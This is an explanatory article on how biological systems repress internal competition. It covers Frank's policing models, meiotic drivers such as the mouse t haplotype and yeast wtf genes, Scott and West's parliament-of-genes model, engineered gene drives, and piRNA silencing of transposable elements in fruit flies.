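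This result may explain why many social insects with permanent worker castes later evolved queens that mate with several males. These castes have arisen only in lineages where the queen mated once, which makes workers as closely related to their siblings as they would be to their own offspring. Twyman and Gardner's model suggests that high relatedness is no longer needed once workers are sterile, so multiple mating can spread if it brings a benefit, such as more stored sperm that lets the queen produce a larger workforce. The same reasoning applies to bodies with a separate germline, but the model does not explain how sterile workers or sterile cells first evolved.

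The model also requires workers to be completely sterile, which is true of only some stingless bees and ants. If workers lay any eggs, or a colony has several queens, selection within the colony returns and all six links fail.

Twyman and Gardner also tested link 4 by introducing a whole group with the better phenotype instead of one variant individual, as might happen when a colony migrates into an area. They suggest that the same method might establish all six links for groups with repressed competition, but they have not shown this.

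### Frank's model of policing

These models begin with groups in which competition has already disappeared. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, examined how this could happen, starting from the origin of cells. Early replicating molecules had to work together, but parasites among them could take the benefits without contributing. Neither kinship nor retaliation is enough to explain their cooperation, because the molecules were of different kinds and had no memory.

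In a later version of the model, the fitness of an individual is

*w* = (1 − *ca* − *dz*)[*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*][1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

where *a* is how much the individual invests in policing and *z* is how hard it competes. The bars mark averages for its group, and *c* and *d* are the costs of policing and competing. The three factors are the individual's vigour after paying these costs, its share of the group's resources, and the group's output. Policing ensures that a fraction *ā* of the resources is divided equally and leaves the rest open to competition. Unpoliced competition also lowers the group's output, as overgrazing lowers the yield of a shared pasture.

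Suppose that nobody polices and that competing costs nothing (*d* = 0). Fitness is then (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*). Competing harder increases an individual's share but lowers the output. If an individual has a gene that raises its *z* slightly, the group's average rises by *r* times as much, because relatives tend to have the gene too. The proportional gain in share is (1 − *r*)/*z*, and the proportional loss in output is *r*/(1 − *z*). These balance at

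*z* = 1 − *r*

Everyone then gets an equal share of the group's output, 1 − *z*, so fitness is *r*. The *r* in this model counts an individual as a member of its own group, so it is never zero. In a group of *N* unrelated individuals, it is 1/*N*.

Now suppose a rare mutant polices a little. It pays *ca*, and its group's average policing rises from zero to *ra*. With *z* still at 1 − *r*, the mutant's fitness is

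*w* = *r*(1 − *ca*)(1 + (1 − *r*)*a*)

For small *a*, this is greater than *r* when

*r* < 1 − *c*

When *r* = 0.25, as in a group of four strangers, and *c* = 0.1, competitiveness without policing is 0.75 and fitness is 0.25. A rare mutant that polices fully (*a* = 1) has a fitness of about 0.39, so policing spreads. When everyone polices fully, fitness is 0.9. When *r* = 0.95, fitness without policing is 0.95. Full policing would lower it to 0.9, and policing does not spread.

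Policing therefore evolves more easily where relatedness is low. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing has little damage to prevent, and policing that carries any fitness penalty cannot spread among perfect clones. Body cells are nearly clones, so their controls on one another must either carry little fitness penalty or respond to mutations that make some cells less related to the rest.

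Policing suppresses competition but can also make individuals more competitive. In the version of the model in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank 1996), competitiveness rises towards (1 − *r*)/[*r*(1 − *c*)] as policing becomes complete. For the example above this is about 3.3, more than four times its original level. Part of an individual's effort now goes into evading control, and competing still has no cost. If policing suddenly failed, the group's output would collapse. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, which withstands great pressure at depth but bursts at the surface. Competitiveness stays lower if competing has a cost (*d* > 0), because most of the effort is wasted when policing is strong.

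Small differences in strength can also concentrate policing in the stronger individuals. Frank considers a group with *c* = 0.1 in which half of the members have 7.5% more resources than average and the other half 7.5% less. At equilibrium the stronger half polices twice as much as the average and the weaker half does not police. The parts of a genome or cell need not police equally either, since a nucleus with thousands of genes can support controls that a mitochondrion with a few dozen cannot.

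### How robust the model is

The advantage of policing at very low relatedness depends partly on Frank's assumption that a policing individual gives up a fraction of its fitness. When *r* is low, it has little fitness to lose. *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* (El Mouden, West and Gardner, 2010) removed this assumption and found that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

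A small change to the calculation shows why this can happen. If the mutant loses a fixed amount of fitness, *ca*, instead of a fraction of it, policing spreads only when *r*(1 − *r*) > *c*. With *c* = 0.1, *r* must lie between about 0.11 and 0.89. Above this range, there is too little competition to suppress. Below it, the group is so unproductive, and so little of the benefit returns to the mutant or its relatives, that policing does not make up for the fitness the mutant loses.

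El Mouden and colleagues also questioned the assumption that policing fully repairs the damage done by selfishness. Without that assumption, complete policing does not evolve. Large groups and stronger competition between relatives also work against policing. The researchers found that selection maintains established policing more readily than it helps policing spread when it is rare, so widespread policing today does not show that policing evolved easily.

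### The debate about enforcement

Ågren and colleagues call enforcement central to cooperation at every level of life. They mention the criticism of Frank's model and note that no general theory covers all the cases, so they built six models, for systems ranging from early replicating molecules to flowers and their pollinators. Enforcement evolved in all six over a wide range of conditions, although high costs could prevent it or make it less effective.

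They argue that being "in the same boat", a common explanation for why genes cooperate, reduces conflict without removing it, because even a small amount of gene transfer between bacterial lineages lets a selfish element spread at its host's expense. But sharing a cell gives genes "a boat to protect", so on this view shared fate often works by making policing worthwhile.

They also put their broad definition of enforcement, which covers any action that evolved partly to reduce selfishness, into mathematical form. An individual experiences a total amount of selfishness

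*y* = Σ *β*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is how selfish partner *i* is and *β*ᵢ is how strongly the individual interacts with it. Enforcement lowers *y* by changing either quantity. Suppose an individual interacts equally with two partners, one with *z* = 0 and the other with *z* = 0.8, so that *y* is 0.4. It can shift nine-tenths of its interaction to the cooperative partner, which lowers *y* to 0.08. Or it can force the selfish partner down to *z* = 0.2, which lowers *y* to 0.1.

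Some of the best evidence comes from comparing related species. Among bees, wasps and ants, fewer workers develop functional ovaries in species whose colonies remove worker-laid eggs more effectively. Fig species that more readily abort unpollinated fruit have wasps that pollinate more often. Evidence also comes from failures of policing. Some honeybee workers lay eggs that escape it, and their descendants can destroy a colony.

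Enforcement therefore occurs at every level and can have large effects, but it is harder to show that cooperation at every level requires it. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement is not always the most important mechanism and that some conflicts resolve themselves. Their survey also covers only systems where researchers have looked for enforcement, though effective enforcement may be easy to miss because it leaves little selfishness to observe.

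Engelhardt and Taborsky accept that enforcement is central but object that this definition is too broad. According to the published reply by Ågren, Davies and Foster, the critics want "enforcement" to keep its everyday meaning of forcing another party to act against its own benefit, and want to separate methods that harm a partner from methods that help or reward it. Ågren and colleagues point out that the everyday definition would include predators and parasites, and argue that harm and help can have the same evolutionary effect. For example, a host can increase its share of useful gut bacteria by feeding them or by poisoning their competitors.

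The reply is convincing about the bacteria, but the broad definition weakens the main claim. The definition covers tit-for-tat, choosing a better partner, a damaged cell killing itself and a rule that excludes the father's mitochondria. These work in very different ways, and finding at least one of them at every level is less surprising than finding the same mechanism everywhere.

### Fair meiosis as a veil of ignorance

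Fair meiosis represses competition so completely that biologists usually think of a genome as a unit. Frank compares fair meiosis to the *veil of ignorance*, an idea from moral philosophy. John Rawls proposed that a just society has the rules people would regard as fair if they did not know what position they would occupy in it. People who do not know whether they will be rich or poor have no reason to favour either group. The economist John Harsanyi had already developed a similar idea.

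Fair meiosis makes it uncertain which of a parent's two alleles will enter a given egg or sperm. Suppose an allele could get into 80% of a mother's eggs but would reduce her offspring from ten to eight. It would reach 6.4 offspring on average, instead of 5, so it would spread. If meiosis stayed fair, the same reduction would leave the allele in only 4 offspring, so selection would act against it.

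In Price's equation, the within-group term is zero because the two alleles, though different, have the same expected reproduction. Each egg still contains only one of them. The biologist Egbert Leigh made this argument about meiosis in 1971 and later compared the genes that suppress drive to a parliament.

The veil of ignorance applies only to the parts of the genome whose transmission is random. A human mitochondrial gene, for example, can spread by helping daughters even if it harms sons.

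The comparison is also limited because fairness arises differently in the two cases. Rawls's citizens choose their rules because they can foresee the consequences, but genes choose nothing. Frank warns that talk of genes' "interests" can mislead. A gene that suppresses meiotic drive spreads because it immediately avoids the harmful mutations that a driving chromosome often carries. The whole genome benefits later, as selection removes those mutations.

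Randomized transmission is harder to evolve when it brings no such immediate gain. In Frank's example, a host randomizes which of its symbionts pass to new hosts. The symbionts can no longer gain by competing, and over many generations they may evolve to compete less. The first host to randomize receives no benefit in the meantime, so the trait spreads only if groups of hosts compete with each other long enough for the symbionts to change.

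## Meiotic drive and its suppression by other genes

A chromosome can bias inheritance in its favor in two main ways. It can disable the gametes that carry its rival, or it can take advantage of the unequal division that makes an egg by ending up in the cell that survives. Both count as meiotic drive, although the disabling often happens after meiosis has finished. Such a chromosome can often spread even when it harms the organism. Genes elsewhere in the genome often stop it, but some drivers have lasted for over a million years.

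### Killing rival gametes

Some house mice carry the *t haplotype*, a set of alleles that are inherited together and span about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one *t* and one ordinary chromosome makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm, but the *t* genes impair the tails of the ordinary ones (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011, *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*). Carroll, Meagher and colleagues (2004), in *Fitness effects of a selfish gene (the Mus t complex) are revealed*, bred carriers in the laboratory. Fathers with one copy passed *t* to 88% of their pups, while mothers with one copy passed it to 43%, which is not significantly different from half.

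A chromosome that kills rival sperm has to spare the sperm that carry it. Lyon (1991), in *The Genetic Basis of Transmission-Ratio Distortion and Male Sterility*, attributes this selective harm to three or more *distorter* genes that act on a *responder* gene. The *t* form of the responder is relatively resistant to the harm. A distorter separated from the resistant responder could end up in sperm that it damages, so the system works only if these genes stay together. Four inversions (stretches of DNA that run in the opposite direction) keep them together by preventing *t* from exchanging DNA with the ordinary chromosome.

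The inversions also make harmful mutations hard to remove. Most *t* variants carry a mutation that kills any embryo with two copies of that variant. Embryos with two different variants survive, but the males are sterile because a double dose of distorters damages even sperm with the resistant responder.

In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a chromosome called *Segregation Distorter* (SD) works in a similar way. It carries a distorter that disrupts the development of sperm with the ordinary chromosome. The distorter targets a block of repeated DNA that is long on sensitive chromosomes and very short on SD.

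Fission yeast has a simpler system, a family of genes called *wtf*. The cell can start reading each driving gene at two points, producing either a short protein that acts as a poison or a longer one that acts as its antidote. According to *Recombination shapes the diversification of the wtf meiotic drivers* (2026), all the spores (the yeast's equivalent of gametes) are exposed to the poison, but only those that inherit the gene make the antidote. Because one stretch of DNA encodes both proteins, exchange between chromosomes cannot separate them as easily as it could separate a distorter from its responder. *Functional constraints of wtf killer meiotic drivers* (2025) reports that killer meiotic drivers have evolved repeatedly in different species and are generally unrelated, yet use only a few kinds of mechanism.

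A killer gene gains more when its carrier makes more gametes than it needs. A yeast cell makes only four spores, so a *wtf* gene that kills the two without it ends up in two spores, the same number as under fair meiosis, and gains only because those spores have fewer competitors. A male mouse makes far more sperm than he needs, so he can lose half of them and still father about as many pups, and more of those pups inherit *t* than would under fair meiosis.

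### Steering into the egg

Egg-making needs no killing, because the division itself discards one of its two products. The cell separates its chromosomes with a *spindle*, a set of protein fibres that attach to the centromeres and pull towards two opposite poles. One pole of the spindle lies near the edge of the cell, where the polar body forms, and the other faces the interior, which becomes the egg. Talbert and Henikoff (2025), in *Centromeres drive and take a break*, put together the steps by which a strong centromere reaches the egg side in mice:

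1. A centromere with more repeated DNA collects more of the proteins that attach it to the spindle.
2. Through a chain of other proteins, it also collects more of two that detach fibres, Aurora B kinase and MCAK.
3. The fibres on the side nearer the edge of the cell carry more of a chemical mark, and MCAK dismantles marked fibres more readily.
4. A strong centromere attached to the edge side therefore lets go more easily than a weak one and can reattach on the egg side.

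In the experiments Hurst describes, 81% of such flips moved the larger centromere from the edge side to the egg side. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* (2021) describes a test of the third step, in which researchers disrupted the signals from the cell's edge. The two sides of the spindle then no longer differed, and strong centromeres need that difference to face the egg.

Researchers disagree about when the centromeres turn. Wu, Lane and colleagues (2018), in *Spindle tubulin and MTOC asymmetries may explain meiotic drive in oocytes*, saw chromosome pairs with unequal centromeres rotate early in the division. *Flavors of Non-Random Meiotic Segregation of Autosomes and Sex Chromosomes* (2021) contrasts this with evidence that centromeres turn only after the spindle has moved to the edge of the cell. The late turning was seen in mice with fused chromosomes and the early turning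 in mice with ordinary ones, so both findings may be right.

Some of the best evidence that extra DNA causes drive comes from a repeated sequence called *R2d2*, which is not at a centromere. *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)* (Zanders and Malik, 2015) reviews work by Didion and colleagues, who found that mothers with one long *R2d2* cluster of about 36 copies passed it to more than half of their pups. In one female, the cluster had collapsed from about 34 copies to 11 and no longer drove, and litters became larger. The most likely explanation is that the long cluster attaches to the spindle as an extra centromere would, but nobody had shown this directly.

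Something similar happens in humans, where two chromosomes sometimes fuse into one. The fused chromosome often has more places for spindle fibres to attach, and Talbert and Henikoff report that women who carry one pass it on more often than the unfused chromosomes.

### How far a harmful driver spreads

In 1957 Bruck published a calculation of how far the *t* haplotype, a driver that kills embryos, can spread. Suppose that embryos with two copies of *t* die, one copy does no harm, and *t* drives only in males. Every adult then has one copy or none, so if the frequency of *t* among adults is *q*, a fraction 2*q* of them carry it.

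Carrier females put *t* into half of their eggs, so a fraction *q* of all eggs have it. Carrier males transmit it through a share *m* of their working sperm, so a fraction 2*mq* of all working sperm have it. If mating is random, the embryos include

- 2*mq*² with two copies, which die
- *q*(1 − 2*mq*) + 2*mq*(1 − *q*) = *q* + 2*mq* − 4*mq*² with one copy

Carriers therefore make up (*q* + 2*mq* − 4*mq*²)/(1 − 2*mq*²) of the survivors. The frequency stops changing when this equals 2*q*, which rearranges to

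4*mq*² − 4*mq* + 2*m* − 1 = 0

Since *q* cannot exceed one half, the solution is

*q* = 1/2 − √(*m*(1 − *m*))/(2*m*)

| Share *m* of a carrier male's sperm that transmit *t* | Frequency *q* | Adults that carry *t* | Embryos that die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fair) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.385 | 77% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |

Stronger drive thus makes *t* more common and kills more embryos. These deaths limit how common *t* becomes but don't stop it from spreading, because embryos almost never inherit two copies while *t* is rare. At that stage, the share of carriers multiplies by ½ + *m* each generation, which is 1.45 when *m* is 0.95. Even if carriers of both sexes left 30% fewer offspring, the factor would be 0.7 × 1.45, or about 1.02, and *t* would still spread.

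Manser and colleagues give *t* frequencies of 0.05 to 0.15 in wild mice, below the 0.33 that the model predicts with *m* = 0.9. Biologists call this discrepancy the *t frequency paradox*.

Part of the explanation is that *t* does more harm than the model assumes. Carroll and colleagues followed 10 populations of mice in large enclosures where males competed for territory. Over one generation, the frequency of *t* ended up 48.5% below the level expected from its drive and 34.3% below the level expected under fair transmission. Males with one copy were worse at holding territories, and females mostly mate with males that hold them.

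Many female mice mate with more than one male, which also puts male carriers of *t* at a disadvantage. Because *t* disables their ordinary sperm, they have fewer working sperm to compete with. Manser and colleagues tracked a barn population near Zurich for five and a half years and saw *t* decline, although carrier females lived longer than others. In their model, if every female mates twice, the shortage of sperm alone reduces the proportion of carriers by about 20%. The reduction is much larger if the remaining sperm are also weaker.

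Females that carry *t* may also avoid breeding with males that carry it. In *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013) found that when two carriers mated, their litters were 40% smaller at birth, close to the 45% loss expected when half of the eggs and 90% of the working sperm carry *t*. In the barn, carrier females were slightly more likely than other females to have pups by ordinary males.

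### The parliament of genes

Territorial failure and sperm competition reduce what *t* gains from drive, but *t* still outnumbers its rival in a carrier's working sperm. A suppressor removes this kind of advantage. The simplest examples are *wtf* genes that have lost the poison and kept the antidote. Edvalson and Larracuente (2025) note in *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* that such copies suppress drive. A spore that inherits the matching antidote survives the poison even without the driver, so the antidote gene survives too.

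Other suppressors gain less directly. A gene on a different chromosome has an even chance of entering each gamete whether or not the driver succeeds, so it shares the harm the driver does to the organism but gets none of the benefit. In 1971 Egbert Leigh argued that almost all the genome is in this position. Since these genes greatly outnumber the driver, a mutation that suppresses it is likely to appear among them and then spread. He therefore compared the genome to a *parliament of genes*.

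Leigh analyzed a driver that distorts the sex ratio. In many flies, a male's sperm carry either an X chromosome, which produces daughters, or a Y, which produces sons. An X that destroys Y-bearing sperm is passed to nearly all of his offspring, so nearly all of them are daughters. As such an X spreads, males become scarce. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if there are two females for every male, a son has on average twice as many offspring as a daughter. A gene on an ordinary chromosome that restores the production of sons therefore leaves more copies in the grandchildren. Suppressors on the Y gain even more, since the driver destroys the sperm that carry them.

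### When a suppressor spreads

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this argument into a general model. A *trait distorter* is a gene that increases its own transmission by moving some trait, such as the sex ratio, away from the value that is best for the individual. A distorter of strength *k* gets into a share (1 + *t*)/2 of a carrier's offspring but reduces the number of those offspring by a fraction *c*. Both *t* and *c* increase with *k*. (This *t* is a number and has nothing to do with the mouse haplotype.) Without suppression, the distorter spreads if

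*c* < *t*(1 − *c*)

The left side is the loss of offspring and the right side is the extra transmission through the offspring that remain. Once the distorter has spread to everyone, a rare suppressor that costs its carriers a fraction *c*ₛ of their offspring multiplies each generation by (1 − *c*ₛ)/(1 − *c*). It therefore spreads if

*c*ₛ < *c*

In one set of Scott and West's calculations, *t* equals *k*, *c* equals *k*/2 and suppression costs 10%.

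| Distorter strength *k* | Offspring that inherit it from a parent with one copy | Offspring lost | Change in a rare suppressor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 5% | −5% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 20% | +12.5% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 40% | +50% |

Weak distorters persist because suppressing them reduces fitness more than tolerating them does. Selection favours suppressing stronger ones, and suppression spreads faster the stronger they are. Selection on the distorter itself makes suppression more likely. In this example a stronger distorter always replaces a weaker one, so *k* rises towards 1, far above the value of 0.2 at which selection begins to favour suppression. Real suppressors probably reduce fitness by much less than 10%. Scott and West cite a fly gene that uses small RNAs to destroy a distorter's messenger RNA, probably with a negligible effect on fitness.

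Suppressors can also eliminate a distorter. If the suppressor is active only where the distorter is present, suppression lowers the fitness of the distorter's carriers and the distorter gets no extra transmission, so it disappears. If the suppressor is always active, it lowers the fitness of carriers and non-carriers alike, and the distorter can remain in the population without any effect.

A suppressor that switches on in the presence of a distorter is the closest thing to reciprocity in meiotic drive. But it responds to a gene in the same organism, and it acts the same way at every encounter. None of the known mechanisms depends on what a partner did earlier. The *wtf* poison, for example, reaches every spore. Suppressors do become common after a distorter has done damage, but through natural selection on the population over generations. Axelrod and Hamilton's explanation of trisomy requires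 one chromosome to retaliate against another, which does not happen here.

Scott and West found the same pattern in three more specific models: an X chromosome that kills Y-bearing sperm, a gene for helping relatives that is active only when it comes from the mother, and a plasmid gene that makes its host produce a substance that benefits the surrounding bacteria. A *plasmid* is a small piece of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. In all three models, distorters either had small effects or provoked suppression.

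These results assume that a suppressor soon appears by mutation. To relax the assumption, Scott and West let distorters and suppressors arise continually across the genome. They call the genes that would gain from a particular distortion a *cabal* and the rest the *commonwealth*, two more of Leigh's terms. If the cabal is a fraction *θ* of the genome, and distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is approximately

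*kθ*/(1 − *θ*)

The genes that would favour extra daughters in women, those on the X chromosome and those inherited through the egg's cytoplasm, make up about 4% of the human genome, so the average distortion would be about 4% of *k*. For the genes on a fruit fly's Y chromosome, which would favour extra sons, it would be about 0.1% of *k*. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate does not change these figures, because it adds distorters and suppressors in the same proportion. The formula becomes less reliable when the cabal approaches half of the genome, because several distorters can then spread at once.

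SD kills rival sperm without gaining from any change in the fly's traits, so SD and the rest of the genome would all benefit from reducing the harm it causes. Scott and West therefore leave SD-like drivers and transposable elements out of their models, and their formulas do not apply to the *t* haplotype. The *t* haplotype still fits poorly with the broader idea of a parliament of genes, because suppressors appear to be rare in wild mice, although researchers have found some in laboratory mice.

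### Hidden drivers

If suppression is common, many genomes that seem to transmit genes fairly should contain silenced drivers. Crosses between separate populations should then expose these drivers by separating them from their suppressors. Scott and West cite crosses between *Drosophila* species that produce skewed sex ratios not seen in either parent species.

Mice may show the same effect. *Non-Mendelian transmission of X chromosomes* (Adams and Pires-daSilva, 2024) describes a breeding programme that mixed the genomes of eight founder strains. More than a third of the resulting lines had a significantly skewed sex ratio. The researchers who analysed the records suspected that mixing had separated distorters from suppressors, but did not identify the genes in each line.

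Drivers separated from their suppressors can also make hybrids sterile. In the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a single location on the X chromosome of a Colombian subspecies causes both sterility and a skewed sex ratio in hybrids with the subspecies from the United States. In an experiment by Bladen and colleagues, described by Edvalson and Larracuente, most males with a driving X from the United States in an otherwise Colombian genome were sterile, while males with an ordinary X from the same source were fertile. The driver may kill all sperm when the genome lacks a suppressor that evolved alongside it, but the genes responsible are unknown.

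Researchers have also watched suppression evolve. When laboratory populations of two *Drosophila* species contained a driving X, suppressors became more common. In one of these species, *D. simulans*, natural populations with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression. In another system, a rare suppressor spread through the whole population in about five generations. Scott and West's model predicts all three results, although the correlation in *D. simulans* alone could not show whether distortion or suppression came first.

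### Drivers that escape suppression

A driver that does little harm can spread to the whole population before a suppressor stops it. Drive then ends because no rival allele is left, and geneticists can no longer detect it within that population. Known drivers are therefore a sample biased toward harmful ones. *Selfish genetic elements* (2018) reports that virtually every known driver has some harmful effect that counters its advantage, and Manser and colleagues suggest that biologists rarely see harmless drivers because they spread too quickly.

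In monkeyflowers, reduced fertility held a driver back long enough for suppression to spread. One version of chromosome 11, called *D*, has an enlarged centromere and drives strongly through female meiosis in crosses with a sister species. Plants with two copies of *D* have worse pollen and produce fewer seeds, which prevents *D* from taking over. Within its own species *D* drives only modestly, at least partly because of a suppressing variant in a region that contains the gene for a centromere protein. This variant appears to have spread around the same time as *D*, about 1,000 years ago. Talbert and Henikoff report that the researchers argue the variant already existed at low frequency, since a new mutation would have needed longer to spread.

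Other genes may evolve to repair the damage a driver leaves behind. Recent experiments found that evolutionary changes in the mouse centromere protein CENP-T reduce how much of it binds to centromeres and improve egg cell survival. Talbert and Henikoff infer that such changes may often compensate for a driver that has already taken over. If so, rapid evolution of centromere proteins does not always indicate suppression.

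Runaway drive may be more likely where male meiosis does not oppose it. Unequal centromeres may disrupt sperm production, which would favour genes that suppress drive. Male ants have only one set of chromosomes and make sperm without meiosis, so they would lack this source of opposition. In the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, repeated centromere DNA takes up on average a third of each chromosome, and researchers have proposed runaway drive as the reason.

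Some drivers also persist for very long periods. The *t* haplotype is one to two million years old. The *wtf* genes have been duplicating for about 119 million years, according to *Modeling the evolution of Schizosaccharomyces pombe populations with multiple killer meiotic drivers* (López Hernández and colleagues, 2024). The paper's model suggests that drivers keep diversifying partly because a duplicate with a new poison and antidote can kill spores that carry only the old version. Selection can therefore favour a new driver even where no suppressor exists.

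Unsuppressed X-chromosome drive is normal in a few groups of animals. Males of the nematode *Auanema* have one X and no Y, so half of their sperm should lack an X and produce sons. Instead, all their working sperm carry an X and sons are rare. Fungus gnats, gall midges and the parasitic worm *Strongyloides ratti* also make only X-bearing sperm. When researchers crossed two *Auanema* strains and inbred the descendants, half of the resulting lines transmitted the X fairly, so the trait depends on particular combinations of genes.

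Adams and Pires-daSilva conclude that this drive may benefit these species. Population growth depends mainly on the number of females, so a population with a few males can grow faster than one with equal numbers of each sex. But a benefit to the population does not explain why genes that restore sons fail to spread. A possible reason in *Auanema* is that some animals are self-fertilizing hermaphrodites. This leaves fewer matings for sons to win, which weakens the selection favouring them.

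### Engineered gene drives

Most engineered gene drives for insects use CRISPR, a system from bacteria that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive contains genes for the cutting enzyme and for a guide molecule that matches a site on the partner chromosome. After the enzyme cuts that site, the cell can repair the break by copying the drive into it. A germline cell that inherited one copy then has two, and nearly all of its gametes receive the drive.

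Sometimes the cell rejoins the cut ends and adds or loses a few letters of DNA. The guide then no longer matches the site, so the site resists further cutting. If the altered gene still works and the drive harms its carriers, selection favours the resistant version. Suppressors can also arise elsewhere in the genome. Designers reduce the risk of resistance at the target by using several guides at once or by choosing sequences that the insect cannot do without, where most alterations are harmful.

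Adams and Pires-daSilva describe simulations of an engineered X chromosome that removes the Y in male mice, so that embryos that would have been male become fertile females with one X. If removal was highly efficient, males became too scarce to fertilize the females and the population crashed. If it was less efficient and each male mated with several females, the extra females made the population grow. A resistance gene that only weakened such a drive could therefore leave more mice than there were before the release, which may be worse than if the drive had failed completely.

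## Small RNAs that silence transposable elements

A transposable element multiplies within the genome, so a parent can pass on more copies than it inherited even if the element does not bias meiosis. Animals and plants limit these elements mainly with small RNAs, short molecules that match an element's sequence and guide proteins to it. This small-RNA machinery can silence an element that is new to the species, whereas a suppressor of meiotic drive usually works against one driver or family of drivers.

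### Why sex lets a harmful element spread

New copies of a transposable element can break genes or make chromosomes exchange the wrong segments, and the enzymes that move the elements can damage DNA, as Kofler (2019) notes in *Dynamics of Transposable Element Invasions with piRNA Clusters*. In an asexual species, a harmful element stays in the lineage where it arose. That lineage leaves fewer offspring than lineages without the element, so it dies out, and the element with it. In a sexual species, a carrier can mate with a non-carrier, and in their offspring the element can copy itself onto the non-carrier's chromosomes. Ågren and colleagues describe sex as the extreme case of gene transfer between lineages.

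Suppose that each copy of a rare element makes *u* new copies per generation and costs its carrier a fraction *s* of its offspring. In a population of constant size, an ordinary harmless gene leaves on average one copy per copy. The number of copies of the element therefore multiplies each generation by

(1 + *u*)(1 − *s*)

The element spreads if this is greater than 1. If *u* is zero, any harm makes the element decline. *The Transposition Rate Has Little Influence on the Plateauing Level* gives estimates of *u* for the P element of fruit flies, 0.051 in cool conditions and 0.154 in warm ones. At the warm rate, each copy could reduce its carrier's number of offspring by up to 13% and the element would still spread.

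### From cluster to egg

Animals silence transposable elements in the germline with *piRNAs* (PIWI-interacting RNAs), which are 23–29 letters long in flies. Researchers know the pathway best from the ovaries of *Drosophila melanogaster*:

1. A copy of the element lands in a *piRNA cluster*, a stretch of DNA up to several hundred thousand letters long and packed with pieces of transposable elements. Clusters make up about 3.5% of the fly's genome.
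2. The cell transcribes the cluster into RNA. *putzig contributes to Piwi-mediated repression of transposon activity in the female germline* describes how a group of proteins that includes Rhino starts this on both DNA strands, without the start signals that ordinary genes need. RNA from one of the strands is *antisense*, meaning that it can pair with the element's own transcripts.
3. An enzyme on the surface of the mitochondria, Zucchini, cuts the long RNAs, and other enzymes trim the pieces, according to the review *piRNA*. Each finished piRNA binds to a protein of the PIWI family.
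4. Two of these proteins, Aubergine and Ago3, cut any transcript that pairs with their piRNA. The cell then cannot use that transcript to make the proteins the element needs to move.
5. The cut pieces become new piRNAs, which guide the cutting of further cluster transcripts, which in turn yield more piRNAs against the element. This *ping-pong cycle* needs transcripts from the element, so it amplifies the response to elements that are active.
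6. A third protein, Piwi, carries piRNAs into the nucleus. *Paramutation-Like Behavior of Genic piRNA-Producing Loci in Drosophila virilis* describes how it adds a chemical mark to the proteins that package matching DNA, which represses transcription there.
7. The mother deposits Piwi and Aubergine, with their piRNAs, in the part of the egg where the offspring's germ cells will form. There, according to *A Small RNA-Based Immune System Defends Germ Cells against Mobile Genetic Elements*, they strengthen transcription of the clusters and start the ping-pong cycle.

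The somatic cells around the developing egg have a simpler piRNA pathway. Some transposable elements resemble retroviruses and, in these cells, form particles that infect the egg. The cells silence these elements with a single PIWI protein, Piwi, and piRNAs that come mostly from one cluster, *flamenco*. They deposit neither Piwi nor piRNAs in the egg.

Plants have no PIWI proteins. They make double-stranded RNA from transposable elements, cut it with Dicer enzymes into short interfering RNAs (*siRNAs*), and use these to guide the addition of methyl groups to matching DNA, which represses that DNA. Researchers have suggested that the plant system responds to a new element once the number of its copies and transcripts passes some threshold. It is unclear how the system would distinguish the element from a very active gene.

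Ågren and colleagues cite the alpine plant *Arabis alpina*, which seems to have lost effective control of one class of transposable elements, the long terminal repeat retrotransposons. It now has more DNA derived from transposable elements than related species have in their entire genomes. The plant survives, so poor control is not always fatal, at least in the short run.

### The P element

In the 1970s, geneticists mated wild *D. melanogaster* males with females from old laboratory stocks. Many of the offspring were sterile, with high rates of mutation and rearranged chromosomes, a syndrome called *hybrid dysgenesis*. The reverse cross, between laboratory males and wild females, gave normal offspring, although it combined the same two sets of genes.

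The cause was the P element, which wild flies had but the laboratory stocks, isolated earlier in the century, did not. A wild female puts piRNAs that silence it into her eggs. A laboratory female has none to pass on, so when a wild male fertilizes her eggs, the P elements from his sperm become active in the offspring's germ cells. Ghanim, Rio and Teixeira (2020) review the evidence in *Mechanism and regulation of P element transposition*. At 29°C, the affected female larvae lose all their germ cells before they become adults. Below 24°C, the offspring show no clear defects, possibly because the enzyme that moves the element works less well at lower temperatures.

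A single P element near the tip of the X chromosome is enough to protect a fly's offspring. In genetic crosses, however, daughters who inherited it from their father could pass on strong protection only if their mother had carried it too. The protection therefore depended on something in the mother's eggs, later identified as piRNAs, as well as on the DNA.

Protection can also develop within a lifetime. Dysgenic daughters begin adult life sterile but gradually recover, according to *piRNA-Guided Transposon Silencing and Response to Stress in Drosophila Germline*. Flies also differ in how well they tolerate the damage. *Invasion of the P elements* (Meiklejohn and Blumenstiel, 2018) describes an experiment in which Kelleher and colleagues crossed females of 660 genotypes, all without P elements, to males that strongly induce dysgenesis. In some genotypes every daughter had at least one mature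 egg chamber, and in others none did. Less active versions of the gene *bruno* made flies more tolerant, which explained part of the difference. Selection can thus favour tolerance while a population still has no effective silencing.

The P element entered *Drosophila melanogaster* from *D. willistoni*, a Central and South American species, after *D. melanogaster* had colonized the Americas. *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans* (Wierzbicki, Pianezza and colleagues, 2025) reports that the element is absent from *D. melanogaster* strains collected around 1950 and present in most collected around 1980. American populations evolved silencing of the element in less than 40 years.

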